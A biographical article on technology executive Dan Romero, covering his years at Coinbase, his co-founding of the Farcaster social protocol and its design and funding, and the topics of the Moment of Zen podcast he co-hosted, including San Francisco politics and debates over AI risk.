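# Dan Romero: Coinbase executive, Farcaster co-founder and podcaster

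## From consulting to vice president at Coinbase, 2014 to 2019

Dan Romero is a technology executive who has worked in cryptocurrency since April 2014, when he joined the exchange Coinbase as its 20th employee. He became vice president of operations in 2017 and general manager and vice president in January 2018. He then ran the international business, took on the institutional business as well in January 2019, and left in April 2019. In 2020 he founded the social network Farcaster with Varun Srinivasan, a former Coinbase colleague, and he ran it as chief executive until its sale in January 2026. Since February 2026 he has worked at Tempo, a blockchain for payments. *Dan Romero*, a CoinDesk conference biography, describes his job there as leading go-to-market, the work of finding customers and partners.

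### What Coinbase sells

Coinbase is a brokerage that sells cryptocurrency to the public for fiat currency and buys it back. Fiat currency is money issued by a state, such as dollars or euros. A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin exists as entries on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep and whose entries are very hard to alter.

Whoever holds the secret key to a coin can spend it. A wallet is software that holds such keys, and custody means holding them on someone else's behalf, as Coinbase does for customers who log in with a password and see a balance. On Laura Shin's podcast Unchained in late 2018, Romero explained the difference by comparing Coinbase's ordinary accounts to Gmail, a service that Google hosts, with all the legal duties of a host. He likened the separate Coinbase Wallet, in which customers keep their own keys, to Chrome, which runs on the user's own computer.

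A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency with a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Coinbase had just added USDC, a stablecoin that the company Circle launched and backs fully with reserves. Romero said active traders had asked for something with a stable price to trade against.

In Compound's *Interview with Dan Romero, Employee #20 at Coinbase*, Romero described three steps in selling Bitcoin to a customer: the company accepts fiat through a bank or card processor, checks that the payment is not fraudulent, and delivers the coins. Fraud is expensive because a bank can reverse a card payment after the company has irreversibly transferred the Bitcoin. Coinbase's commission was typically about 1 percent, according to *Coinbase Hires Twitter Executive Tina Bhatnagar to Improve Operations* (Roberts, 2018), so one stolen purchase of $100 costs the company as much as it earns in fees on a hundred honest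 purchases of the same size. The company also cannot make these sales unless a bank accepts it as a client.

### Duke, Bain and a job he turned down

Romero graduated from Duke University in 2010 with a degree in English. BTW Media's profile lists his degree as economics, but the Duke English department's page *Daniel Romero* includes him among its graduates, and he said "I was an English major" in a talk excerpted in Alliance's *Dan Romero's One Big Tip for Non-Technical Crypto Founders*. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Friendly Exit*, his LinkedIn profile showed an internship at the news site TechCrunch, three years at the consultancy Bain & Company and one year in business development at Envoy, a software startup. He worked for Bain in Boston and moved to the San Francisco area in 2013.

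Romero already knew Fred Ehrsam, one of Coinbase's two founders, from college. In 2013, when the company had more demand than it could handle, Ehrsam offered him a customer support job, but he declined. He had not read the paper that first described Bitcoin, and he thought Bitcoin was "magic internet money". He recalled in Crypto Podcast Goods' *Dan Romero on Decentralized Protocols & Social Networks* that he changed his mind because the engineers he found most interesting were all absorbed in it. He read the paper, and a year after the first offer he asked Ehrsam for any available role.

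Besides payments, Romero was attracted by the idea that a blockchain could run programs that nobody could later switch off. He still remembered Lighthouse, a crowdfunding tool that the developer Mike Hearn had built on Bitcoin by 2014. Given that interest, Coinbase was, in his words, "a little bit of an unexpected detour". It was a heavily regulated financial company and never prioritized building on blockchains during his five years there.

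### Merchants and banks

His first assignment was to find uses for Bitcoin, which meant persuading merchants such as Dell and Expedia to accept it. Paying with Bitcoin did not catch on, and Romero told Compound that he spent the first year "not moving the needle at all". He found useful work more or less by accident, when Coinbase needed banks and he became the person who looked for them.

He spent the summer of 2014 traveling through Europe, where Coinbase was about to launch, and met dozens of banks. One in Estonia agreed to work with Coinbase and was still a partner more than four years later. Over that first year he had between 50 and 100 bank meetings worldwide, and three or four banks agreed to become partners. These numbers are his own recollection from years later.

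Romero gave Unchained two reasons for the refusals. The first was regulatory. US law treats crypto firms as money services businesses, a category that also includes money transmitters, and under Operation Choke Point, a 2013 government initiative, banks felt pressure to drop such clients. The second was the industry's own reputation. Many bankers knew Bitcoin, if at all, from Silk Road, an online drug market, and Mt. Gox, an exchange that collapsed in 2014, and he thought there had been few reputable firms to offset those examples. In a later essay he added that payments earn banks thin margins on high volume and carry a small risk of very bad publicity. Coinbase could not bypass the banks, because direct access to US payment systems requires a bank charter, and new charters had been nearly unobtainable for years.

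Romero relied mostly on persistence. He wrote to strangers on LinkedIn, went to conferences and got introductions from Ribbit Capital, an early Coinbase investor that specialized in financial technology. In meetings, a compliance officer might test him by asking about the company's "BSA program" without explaining that BSA stood for the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. At first he often didn't know the answers, but he wrote down the questions he had missed and could answer them by the next meeting.

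### The failures of 2017

By Romero's account, Coinbase barely grew between 2014 and 2017. Many colleagues left, and he nearly did too. Then the price of Bitcoin rose sharply, and customers arrived faster than the company could serve them. The website went down and support requests went unanswered. Complaints filled Twitter, and Romero called both failures "very public and very embarrassing".

By then Romero was vice president of operations, a role close in scope to chief operating officer. He oversaw six or seven functions but had no meaningful experience of managing any of them. He knew how the business fitted together, but within about six months it was clear that this was not enough. He and Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's co-founder and chief executive, agreed to look for a chief operating officer, partly to make recruitment easier. Romero said that experienced executives will work for a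 founder, but not for an early employee whom the founder has promoted.

The replacements came quickly. Hackett (2017) reported in *As Bitcoin Prices Soar, Cryptocurrency ‘Unicorn’ Coinbase Levels Up* that the company hired Asiff Hirji, formerly of the brokerage TD Ameritrade, as president and chief operating officer in December 2017. In January 2018 Tina Bhatnagar arrived from Twitter, where she had built up customer service, to run operations and technology. Romero said that by the end of that year Coinbase was resolving 90 percent of support cases within 48 hours, whereas in 2017 it had mainly measured how long customers waited for a first reply. He credited Bhatnagar, but the fall in volumes, which he conceded, must also have helped.

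Romero has since told this story as advice to early employees, who he thinks overrate titles. He argues that an employee with shares gains more from a well-run company than from running a large department, and that a founder will keep giving hard problems to someone who steps aside without a fight. Stepping aside worked out well for Romero himself, who remained a vice president and moved to another part of the company.

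That part was the consumer business, Coinbase.com and the mobile apps. He became general manager and vice president in January 2018, according to Fintech Nexus, and soon told an interviewer that Coinbase should become for cryptocurrency what Google is for search. By late 2018 he was also running international expansion, with Japan as an early target. Japan issues one national license for crypto exchanges, while in the United States Coinbase had to deal with each state separately. After several large thefts from exchanges in Japan, the regulator there cared most about security, which Romero considered Coinbase's strength.

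### More coins, and the Bitcoin Cash question

For years Coinbase had offered very few currencies. Roberts (2018) reported in *Coinbase Raises $300 Million, Cites Prospect of ‘Thousands’ of Crypto Assets* that the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $8 billion in October 2018 and spoke of one day supporting many more currencies. Shin interviewed Romero a few weeks later and asked why the company was abandoning its caution.

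He objected to the word "loosening". He said that customers' top request was for more coins, and that when Coinbase had seven and other exchanges had more than 200, those customers went to places whose security they trusted less. He planned to list every legal coin that met a minimum standard and, much as a stockbroker does, give buyers enough information to choose for themselves. To show why anyone would need so many currencies, he imagined a social network that paid people in its own coin for funny posts, and said they might prefer to swap that coin for Bitcoin.

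The comparison with a stockbroker is imperfect because publicly traded companies must file accounts every quarter, while the makers of a new coin had no such duty. Romero came close to saying this, but could point only to outside projects that were trying to fill that gap. Shin asked whether Coinbase was worried that two of the coins it had recently added had first been sold in initial coin offerings. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had just said that anyone raising money this way should assume the coin is a security, an investment subject to the same kind of rules as a share. Romero said he was confident in the process. A listing team compiled a file on each coin, the legal, compliance and security teams could each veto it, and a senior group gave final approval. Asked how many people decided, he said "more than one and less than 50."

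That number mattered because anyone who knew of a listing in advance could profit from it. In December 2017, the price of Bitcoin Cash, an offshoot of Bitcoin, had jumped shortly before Coinbase began to offer it, and Armstrong announced an investigation (Roberts, 2017, *Coinbase Is Investigating Possible Bitcoin Cash Insider Trading by Employees*). The investigation ended the following July. Two law firms, which Coinbase did not name, found no wrongdoing, and the company disciplined nobody, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase clears employees of Bitcoin Cash insider trading* (2018).

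Shin asked how Coinbase could even detect such trading, since an employee would have to buy the coin on another exchange before Coinbase listed it. Romero answered in general terms. He said that every public company has confidential information that employees could misuse, and that the first safeguard is to hire people who won't. He added that Coinbase had further controls but had not made all of them public. When Shin asked how it would investigate a suspicion, he declined to give specifics. He also declined to say what the law firms had found to explain the rise in trading in the hours before the announcement, saying he could not go beyond what the company had published. He may have had good legal grounds for silence, but listeners could not judge the inquiry without knowing the reasoning behind its conclusion.

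Shin's general worry was justified. Years after Romero left, a federal judge sentenced Ishan Wahi, a former Coinbase product manager, to two years in prison for tipping off his brother and a friend about upcoming listings. *Former Coinbase Insider Sentenced In First Ever Cryptocurrency Insider Trading Case*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, concerns later listings and has no bearing on whether anyone traded ahead of Bitcoin Cash.

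### Departure in April 2019

Adam White, who had led Coinbase's sales to Wall Street, left in October 2018 for Bakkt, a rival venture of the company that owns the New York Stock Exchange. Coinbase lined up Jonathan Kellner, former chief executive of the brokerage Instinet, to replace him, then decided against it, and in January 2019 Romero took the role, his last at Coinbase. Coinbase now wanted to serve crypto funds more than banks. *Coinbase is Pivoting Away From Wall Street Crypto Push* (Chong, 2019) relayed Romero's comment that its "focus on mainstream financial brands has cooled off slightly".

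On April 12, 2019, after about three months in the job, he announced in a blog post that he was leaving. The Block's *Dan Romero departs Coinbase, continuing the exodus of institutional talent* grouped his departure with those of White and Christine Sandler, the director of institutional sales, who went to Fidelity. Executives outside that team left too. Jeremy Henrickson, the chief product officer, had left in December, and Hirji and the chief technology officer, Balaji Srinivasan (a different person from Varun Srinivasan), left in May. Bloomberg's *Coinbase says COO has left crypto exchange* includes the company's response to analysts' concerns. Coinbase said that it held more than $1 billion of crypto in custody for institutions and that its share of trading on regulated US exchanges had risen from 17 percent to half in two years.

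Romero had publicly defended the change of strategy three months before he left, so disagreement with it may not explain his exit. The passages of his farewell post that reporters quoted give no reason for leaving. He thanked Armstrong and Ehrsam for "taking a bet on me", noted that the company had grown from 20 people to more than 700, and said he would take some time to decide what came next. Abdel-Qader (2019), in *Coinbase’s Dan Romero Leaves Amid Executive Exodus*, highlighted a line saying that staying true to a mission can require unpopular decisions, and observed that Romero had not tied it to his own departure.

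### The case for pragmatism

Nine months later, on January 3, 2020, Romero published *Coinbase's Pragmatic Crypto Culture* on the website Nakamoto. He attributed Coinbase's success to a willingness to compromise that believers in cryptocurrency tend to despise. Bitcoin's early users wanted money that no company or government controlled, but Coinbase stored bitcoin centrally and in most cases had sole access to the keys.

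Romero's practical defense was that customers wanted Coinbase to hold their keys. Beginners did not want to manage keys themselves, and fund managers needed a custodian with the right legal certifications. Coinbase could also send a password reset to someone who had bought some Bitcoin, forgotten about it and come back a year later, whereas someone who loses the key to their own wallet loses the money. Romero made the point again in 2023, when he said that crypto users claim to prefer holding their own keys but show by their behavior that they prefer password reset.

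Romero also had an answer for the believers, arguing that cryptocurrency was less about trusting no one than about choosing whom to trust. Customers could leave coins with Coinbase, move them to a private wallet or keep some money in a normal bank, and the minority who held their own keys would keep the custodians honest. That argument depends on customers being able to withdraw their coins, which Coinbase allowed. It is weaker if most of them never learn how, and Romero admitted that beginners would need time to become experts.

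To let people buy coins with dollars, Coinbase obtained dozens of licenses and had to keep its few banks content. Romero wrote that this sometimes meant concessions, "especially around deplatforming customers that posed a regulatory or partnership risk", which meant closing their access to the service. The phrase "partnership risk" is uncomfortable because it covers people who may have broken no law but whose business made a bank nervous. Romero does not say how many customers Coinbase removed or how it picked them. He judged the tradeoffs right because millions of people had been able to buy their first cryptocurrency. The customers Coinbase turned away could still hold their own keys, but they had to find somewhere else to turn dollars into Bitcoin.

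## Founding Farcaster and raising $180 million, 2020 to 2024

In 2020 Romero and Varun Srinivasan started work on an idea they called RSS+. Websites use RSS to publish new posts as feeds, and subscribers can collect feeds from many sites in any reader program they like. Writers reach subscribers without going through a company, but subscribers have to find the feeds and keep the list themselves. On the podcast Mint in 2022, Romero said he wanted to combine the openness of RSS and email with the ease of use of a centralized network such as Twitter. RSS and email are protocols, public sets of rules that let separately built programs exchange data.

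Srinivasan told another podcast, Zero Knowledge, in 2024 that after Coinbase the two of them wanted a project worth a ten-year bet. Email, text messages and the web all run on protocols that many companies share, and he wondered why social media did not. Both men also remembered a more open period, when outside developers built many of the apps for Twitter. One of those developers invented the pull-down gesture for refreshing a feed. Twitter and Facebook later restricted the access these apps depended on, and Srinivasan said serious developers stopped building on social networks.

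RSS+ went through "a few iterations" before it became Farcaster, Romero said in a July 2022 announcement that appears in The Block's *Ex-Coinbase exec raises $30 million led by a16z for decentralized social network*. The founders' company was Merkle Manufactory. Someone registered the username @farcaster in August 2021, according to a sample record in Farcaster's technical documentation, *Snapchain*, and Romero told Mint that he had launched the network that year. A forum post, *What is Farcaster, and why did it raise 150M*, dates the change of name to the summer of 2022, about a year too late.

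### Sufficient decentralization

Srinivasan (2022) published the theory on January 11, 2022, in the essay *Sufficient Decentralization for Social Networks*. The essay called a network sufficiently decentralized if two users can find each other and communicate even when everyone else on it wants to stop them. For this, users need to be able to claim a unique username, post messages under it and read messages from any other valid name. Developers also need to be able to build many clients, the apps through which people use a protocol, because a network's only client could block a conversation.

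Srinivasan thought companies could run everything else centrally, because people want threaded feeds, notifications and suggestions of whom to follow, and would want new features faster than anyone could decentralize them. Email already works this way, since sending a message is part of the protocol while each provider builds its own spam filter. He also wanted to keep posts off the blockchain. Social networks produce petabytes of data a year, which would be very expensive to store there, and users like being able to delete things, which is difficult on a blockchain.

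That left the registry of names. If two people try to claim @alice at the same moment, there has to be a way to decide who gets it, and a blockchain can provide one without a company in charge. Alice signs her messages with a private key, and the registry lists the matching public key under her name. Anyone who receives a message from @alice can check the signature against the public key to confirm that it is hers.

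*Sufficient Decentralization for Social Networks* considers what would happen if most people left their data with a few large hosts, as they leave their email with Google, and those hosts banded together to charge more. Srinivasan argued that users would switch to new hosts, as they can with email. How easily they can switch depends on who owns the address. Romero pointed out on Mint that nobody can take a Gmail address to Yahoo, but someone who owns a domain name can move it to any provider. Farcaster gives every user the equivalent of a domain.

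Romero explained the idea by comparing Coinbase with Twitter. If Coinbase closes a customer's account, the customer can withdraw the coins and use them elsewhere, whereas a person removed from Twitter loses every follower. He had also cited the option of leaving when he defended Coinbase in 2020. For Farcaster, he proposed starting with a centralized product and decentralizing only what was needed to guarantee users and developers that option.

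### How a post travels

Suppose Alice wants to post "Hello @bob". She first needs an account, which she creates by sending a transaction from her wallet to a program on a blockchain. The program assigns her a permanent account number. Her followers are linked to this number, so she can change her username without losing them. She can also name a second address that can recover the account if she loses her key.

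She then rents storage for a year. Farcaster's *Messages* lists a price of $7 for 5,000 posts and smaller allowances of likes and follows, though the company has changed both the price and the allowances several times. An account that reaches its limit loses its oldest post whenever it adds a new one. Rent deters people from flooding the network without charging them for every post, which Srinivasan thought would discourage conversation.

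Next Alice authorizes an app. The app creates its own pair of keys, and she registers its public key on the blockchain. The app can now post for her but cannot give her account away, and she can use several apps at once, each with its own key. She can also cancel a key. In an early design note, the Farcaster team pointed out that users can backdate posts, so nobody could tell Alice's genuine old posts from those of a thief who had stolen the key. The team's solution was to delete everything the key had ever signed.

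These are nearly the only steps that take place on a blockchain, according to *Architecture*, a guide by Neynar, which bought Farcaster in 2026. The rest happens on ordinary servers. The app writes the message, signs it with its key and sends it to a server, which until 2025 was one of many "hubs". The hub checks that the signature is valid, that Alice authorized the key and that she has paid her rent. It then stores the message and passes it to other hubs, which make the same checks. Bob can then open any client, which fetches the message from a hub and determines where it appears in his feed.

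Every hub kept a copy of the whole network, which was 140 gigabytes in mid-2024. Srinivasan said a newcomer could download it in an hour and a half. Hubs followed simple rules so that they did not have to agree on the order of events, which the computers behind a currency must do to stop people from spending the same coin twice. For example, if Alice posted something and then deleted it, some hubs might receive the deletion first, but a deletion always won, so all hubs ended up with the same result.

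### What changed later

The founders reached this design by trial and error. The first version of Farcaster kept identities on the blockchain and each user's posts on a server the user chose, much as the 2022 essay proposed. Within a few months the servers had fallen out of sync. The company was already working on a second version, the one with hubs, when it announced its funding in July 2022.

Farcaster also changed blockchains. Its account registry was for a time on Goerli, a test network for Ethereum, the largest blockchain for running programs. The team wrote in its design notes that it needed a secure and stable network on which registering an account would cost less than $1 in fees. The protocol now relies on Optimism, according to IQ.wiki's *Farcaster*. Optimism lowers the cost of each transaction by handling transactions in batches and then settling them on Ethereum.

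Hubs passed messages along informally, and a hub that missed one could not easily tell. In early 2025, Ye, Yang and colleagues sent 28,116 test posts into 2,267 hubs and timed their arrival at the others (*Behind Farcaster*, 2026). About 80 percent of the posts reached half of the other hubs within 9.2 minutes, and the rest took up to 57 minutes. The researchers also found that the hubs were less independent than their number suggested. A fifth of the hubs received 91 percent of the posts that apps submitted, and more than half of the hubs' internet addresses belonged to one hosting company, Contabo.

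The company replaced hubs with a new storage layer, Snapchain, on April 15, 2025, according to *Snapchain Mainnet Public*, Warpcast's timetable for developers. A small committee of computers, called validators, puts all posts in order in numbered blocks. A server that misses a block can detect the gap and download it. This solves the problem of drift, but validators can leave out a person's posts, and more than two-thirds of them acting together could silence a user, according to Snapchain's own documentation.

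The danger is greater when there are very few validators. That October, a developer who writes as vrypan (2025) complained in *Snapchain and static blogs* that the network depended on one validator, or perhaps two, run by Merkle Manufactory and maybe Neynar. The number is his best guess, because he had asked many times without getting a reply. If he was right, Alice still controlled her account number and keys but could not post without the consent of one or two companies, which Srinivasan's standard does not allow.

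### The app and its first users

Outsiders often confused Farcaster, the protocol, with Warpcast, the app most people used to reach it, because Merkle Manufactory built both. Srinivasan described Warpcast as 80 percent Twitter and 20 percent Reddit. Other developers could build competing clients, and by 2022 they had made a few simple ones, such as a site that displayed only posts with pictures. Most of these could read from the network but not yet write to it.

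Romero believed nobody would switch to a rough app merely because it was decentralized, so he put the company's effort into its own client. He brought in the first users in 2021. A year later he was still calling the app the Merkle Manufactory client. It was called Warpcast by the time of the 2024 funding round, and the company renamed it Farcaster in May 2025.

Romero recruited many of the early users himself. He started with friends from Twitter and professional contacts who had long talked about the need for a decentralized alternative, and walked each of them through signing up. They were impressed, he told Mint, but would "never come back". He asked them why, and eventually concluded that someone with 500,000 followers on Twitter and 80 on a new network could not justify the time, however much they liked the idea.

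He drew two lessons from this. The first was to stop measuring Farcaster against Twitter's roughly 200 million daily users, most of whom only read. He wanted the much smaller group who used Twitter to argue about ideas and meet others in their field, and who suffered most from its spam. The second was to grow slowly. By the time of the interview, about 3,000 people had joined by invitation, and Romero offered an invitation to any listener who messaged DWR, his handle on Twitter, now X. He told Mint that he had kept his followers when he changed his Twitter username to DWR because Twitter, like Farcaster, attaches follows to an internal number. He posts on Farcaster as dwr.eth.

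Romero preferred subscriptions to advertising, a model that suited a small network. He gave the example of a feature that let people find what they wanted in nine and a half minutes a day instead of ten, which subscribers would welcome but advertisers would count as a loss. The founders later said on the podcast The Slow Hunch that they had at first paid too much attention to architecture and too little to gaining users.

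### From 3,000 users to a $1 billion valuation

Merkle Manufactory announced its first large funding round, of $30 million, on July 12, 2022. The cryptocurrency arm of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, a16z crypto, led the round. Romero knew several of the other investors from his previous job at Coinbase, including Coinbase Ventures, Balaji Srinivasan and Ribbit Capital, which had once introduced him to banks. Farcaster was still in private testing at the time.

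From October 2023, anyone who paid the fee could join without an invitation. On January 26, 2024, the company added Frames, which let developers put small interactive apps inside posts, so a reader could play a game or buy a digital collectible without leaving the feed. Daily use surged, and Ye and colleagues date the network's first major wave of new accounts to February 2024. Srinivasan had written in his essay that a new network needs a form of communication that people cannot get elsewhere, and Frames came closer to that than anything before it.

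By March the company was discussing a new round with investors. On May 21, 2024, Romero announced that it had raised $150 million in a round led by Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. Andreessen Horowitz joined again, along with Haun Ventures, Union Square Ventures, Variant and Standard Crypto. The round reportedly valued the company at $1 billion. Khatri ranked it in *The Funding* as the second-largest crypto funding round of the year so far, after a $225 million round for the blockchain company Monad.

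Romero wanted to spend the money on gaining users and on tools for developers, according to Blockworks' *Farcaster secures $150M to grow users, add tools for decentralized social media*. Cryptonewz's *Farcaster, Blockchain-Based Social Media Startup, Raises $150M, Led by Paradigm* (2024) quotes him as writing that the money would support the work "for many years to come". He and Srinivasan sold the network 20 months later.

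He cited 350,000 paid sign-ups since October and a 50-fold rise in activity as evidence of progress, according to The Block's *Paradigm leads $150 million raise for web3 social media platform Farcaster*. The rise in activity is less impressive than it sounds because it started from an invitation-only network. The sign-ups are better evidence because each one cost money, but the price was only a few dollars. A speculator would happily pay that for a chance at an airdrop, a free handout of new tokens to users, and Srinivasan acknowledged in the same period that some people ran automated accounts on Farcaster in the hope of one.

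Far fewer people used the network on a given day, with counts from 2024 ranging from about 45,000 to 80,000. The counts differ partly because an app's maker can count everyone who opens it, while an outsider reading the public data sees only accounts that post, like or follow. Fortune's *Crypto social media platform Farcaster has about 50000 daily users* (2024) compared the network to a niche server on the chat service Discord. The valuation came to $20,000 per daily user at 50,000 users, and still $12,500 at the highest count.

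Later data suggest that many of the sign-ups did not last. Ye and colleagues found that 258,338 accounts, or 29 percent, had let all their storage expire by the end of March 2025. In May the median account was using 0.1 percent of its allowance for posts, or two to five posts. Storage fees had brought in about $2.5 million since the start. Investors did not have these data in May 2024, but they could already see that at most about one in four paid accounts was active on a typical day.

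Investors backed Farcaster for its potential. Union Square Ventures said it invested because it saw the prospect of an internet where people own their identity and can take their audience from one app to another, and because the founders had long experience of working together. Seth Ginns, managing partner of the crypto investment firm CoinFund, told Fortune that crypto social projects keep attracting bursts of excitement and then fading, which investors take as a sign that the demand is real but the right founder has yet to appear. "They're betting on Dan," he said. The repeated failures could equally mean that the demand is weak, and Ginns said it was unclear whether Farcaster differed enough from other networks to keep growing.

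Fortune also reported a more cynical explanation. Venture firms charge fees for managing other people's money, so a firm with money left over from the boom years earns more by investing it than by returning it. That gives the firm a reason to make a large investment whether or not the company needs the money. Merkle Manufactory had a team of 13 when the $150 million round closed, so it raised more than $11 million per team member.

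## Co-hosting the Moment of Zen podcast

While running Farcaster, Romero co-hosted Moment of Zen, a podcast on technology, business and politics, with Erik Torenberg and Antonio García Martínez. Torenberg, the founder of the podcast network Turpentine, was the most regular host. García Martínez wrote the book *Chaos Monkeys* and founded the startup Spindl. The three hosts billed the show as a weekly conversation with "frequent special guests".

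Moment of Zen began around the end of 2022. Episode 12 came out on March 11, 2023, so if episodes were weekly, the first would have appeared in late December. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was the guest on the first two episodes, and one topic was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released on November 30, 2022.

The hosts did not all appear in every episode. Moment of Zen released 24 episodes between November 6, 2023, and March 23, 2024. Its listings name Romero in 17, including two repeats of older recordings, and García Martínez in nine. Often, Romero and Torenberg were the only speakers.

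The notes for most episodes consist of a short description and a list of topics with timestamps, and they rarely identify who argued what. A heading such as "California is a class society based on land" could summarize the view of a guest, a host or everyone present. The notes are therefore better evidence of the topics Romero discussed than of his opinions.

Several guests had a financial connection to Romero. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had backed Farcaster, and Chris Dixon, a general partner at the firm, came on in February 2024 to discuss his book *Read Write Own*. Li Jin appeared that April, six weeks before Romero announced that her firm, Variant, had joined Farcaster's $150 million round. Romero had reason not to antagonize his investors, so the show was unlikely to include hard questions about crypto or venture capital.

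### San Francisco

The hosts repeatedly discussed how San Francisco was run. On July 29, 2023, Romero and Torenberg talked with the economist Noah Smith for an hour and a half about housing, land use and policing. They discussed the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, whose supporters want cities to allow more homes, and Proposition 13. This California law limits how fast a property's taxable value can rise until the owner sells, so a longtime owner can pay far less tax than a newcomer next door.

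The Moment of Zen notes list other topics from the conversation, including whether Los Angeles was better run, how Japan manages to build, and the claim that San Francisco's YIMBYs had lost because of crime. They do not attribute any of these views to Romero or mention a disagreement with Smith.

The show's most controversial guest on the subject was Balaji Srinivasan, Romero's former Coinbase colleague and an investor in Farcaster. Srinivasan wrote *The Network State*, a book about founding new countries that begin as online communities. The first part of his interview with Romero and Torenberg came out on September 8, 2023, and ran for more than two hours. He divided the city into tribes of Blues (liberal Democrats), Reds (Republicans) and Grays (people loyal to the technology industry), and he wanted the Grays to take over.

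According to The New Republic's *The Tech Baron Seeking to Purge San Francisco of “Blues”*, Srinivasan proposed that Grays wear gray T-shirts and carry ID cards to enter the parts of the city they controlled. Reds could enter too, but "no Blues should be welcomed there". Grays would win over the police with weekly banquets and find officers' relatives security jobs at tech companies. He also imagined a Gray Pride parade of 50,000 people, with drones overhead.

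The Nerd Reich's *Cool Gray City of Tech Authoritarians* reproduces more of Srinivasan's reasoning. He divided San Francisco's annual budget of $12 billion among the mayor and the supervisors (the city's legislators) to get roughly $1 billion each. He concluded that they were "political billionaires", richer in practice than technology founders whose wealth is mostly tied up in stock. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is poor because a supervisor has one vote on a public budget and cannot spend a portion of it at will.

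Srinivasan said it was already legal to restrict entry to privately owned buildings and to find jobs for police officers' families. The Nerd Reich's writer, who had worked in government and politics for 15 years, thought the police plan sounded like a criminal racket to steer public resources toward private interests. The article also dismissed the hosts of such interviews as "sycophantic fanboys".

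Neither article quotes Romero, so neither shows whether he challenged the plan, and it would be wrong to attribute it to him just because he was in the conversation. He and Torenberg discussed the interview between themselves at the end of the first part, but the notes describe that segment only as "Dan and Erik debrief".

The two hosts discussed Srinivasan's ideas again on September 25, in Moment of Zen's *Ideas from Balaji and Curtis That Changed Our Minds* (2023). The episode's title is the clearest written sign that Srinivasan had influenced Romero. Curtis is Curtis Yarvin, a writer who compares governments unfavorably with companies and who helped move some Silicon Valley libertarians to the right. It is unclear from the notes which ideas changed whose mind. One heading, "Good ideas, bad UI" (user interface, the part of a product that people see and touch), suggests some reservation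 and may have meant that the ideas were better than their presentation.

Another topic that day was why leaving San Francisco is futile. The notes compare the city to Twitter because both have network effects, becoming more useful to each person as more people join. It is unclear which host made the comparison, but Romero knew the problem from Farcaster's early days.

In the Moment of Zen episode *Balaji's Gray Tribe, Fixing SF*, released on November 13, 2023, Romero and Torenberg spent 64 minutes discussing whether people unhappy with San Francisco should reform it or leave. They also considered what it would take to get talented people to move to the same new city. The episode description does not include Romero's preference between reforming San Francisco and leaving.

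### Harvard and presidential politics

Few headings in the episode notes attribute an opinion to Romero by name. One that does is from July 2, 2023, days after the Supreme Court ruled against affirmative action, the practice of considering race in college admissions. The segment, called "Why Dan is not a fan of Harvard", starts about half an hour into the episode, after a discussion of ending preferences for the children of alumni, and lasts about six minutes. The notes don't include his reasons. Near the end of the episode, he and Torenberg discussed the strongest case they could make for affirmative action.

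The hosts often discussed elite universities. In another episode from 2023, they argued with the investor Katherine Boyle and the journalist Mike Solana about whether a liberal arts degree is worth having. Four of the five participants, including Romero, had one. In January 2024, Romero and Torenberg discussed the investor Bill Ackman's dispute with Harvard and how hard it would be to displace such schools.

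In September 2023 the two of them assessed Vivek Ramaswamy, a businessman then seeking the Republican presidential nomination, before playing an interview Torenberg had recorded with him that spring. They discussed why Democrats do not nominate business people and how Ramaswamy differed from Donald Trump on immigration. Episode notes from later that month listed "Dan's thinking around the next successful candidate" but did not name the candidate. The following January they talked about what a Trump victory might mean, and Yarvin joined them to discuss Franklin Roosevelt's leadership style and radical changes to institutions such as Harvard.

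Other guests had different politics, so Romero's own cannot be inferred from the guest list. Smith returned on Christmas Eve 2023 to discuss, among other things, whether people overuse the word "fascism".

### OpenAI and the argument over AI risk

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman. Romero, Torenberg and García Martínez recorded an episode about it at noon two days later, while the outcome was still uncertain.

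OpenAI had an unusual structure in which a nonprofit board controlled the business, so the board could remove Altman without the consent of investors, including Microsoft, the largest. The hosts discussed this structure, Microsoft's influence and the company's need for computing power and the energy to run it. They also compared Altman's importance with that of Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, and Elon Musk. Moment of Zen's *The Sam Altman Episode* (2023) includes a segment on the betting odds for Altman's future, but the notes do not record how Romero would have bet or whether he thought the board was right. Altman was back in charge within days, and Romero and Torenberg returned to the subject on November 24.

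Part of the Altman episode covered the conflict between effective altruism and effective accelerationism (e/acc). Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many prioritize preventing a catastrophe caused by AI. Effective accelerationists want technology to advance faster and think slowing it down does more harm.

Romero had already taken part in a debate on this question in Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), which ran for more than two hours. The guests were two founders of e/acc, who used the pseudonyms Bayeslord and Beff Jezos, and the podcaster Nathan Labenz. The group spent most of the first hour on the movement's ideas and why its supporters considered AI safety the wrong way to frame the issue. They then spent about ten minutes on objections to e/acc before turning to the case for AI safety.

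The accelerationist argument in the notes is that people who want to delay AI count the disasters they might prevent but may leave out the benefits that everyone loses in the meantime. The group asked whether society would "botch AI like we botched nuclear", a comparison that fits the argument if fear of accidents kept a useful source of energy from spreading. They also asked whether people today are in the position of Neanderthals before modern humans arrived. If so, the disaster can't be compared with lost benefits, because a species that has been replaced cannot make up for its mistake later. It is unclear from the notes which side Romero took, if any.

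Two weeks before that debate, the three hosts had discussed "AI doomerism" with Amjad Masad, founder of the software company Replit. The notes for that episode name García Martínez as a critic of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Andreessen came back in July 2023 to talk about his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, and Jezos returned in December, days after Forbes revealed his identity.

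On September 7, 2024, Moment of Zen reran an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that Torenberg and Smith had conducted for Econ 102, another Turpentine podcast. Romero did not take part in the interview.

### Social media, startups and crypto

Some episodes related to Romero's work on Farcaster. In July 2023 Meta launched Threads, a rival to Twitter, and the hosts discussed it with Solana and then for two hours with the writer Eugene Wei. The conversation with Wei covered whether new social networks can compete with established ones, and whether users should be able to take their followers with them when they leave, an idea that Farcaster's design depended on.

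On August 26 Romero and Torenberg devoted most of an episode to crypto. Romero gave his view of friend.tech, a new app where people traded access to one another, and the two hosts discussed how crypto might reach a billion users. One of them predicted that startups would move away from business models that depend on venture capital.

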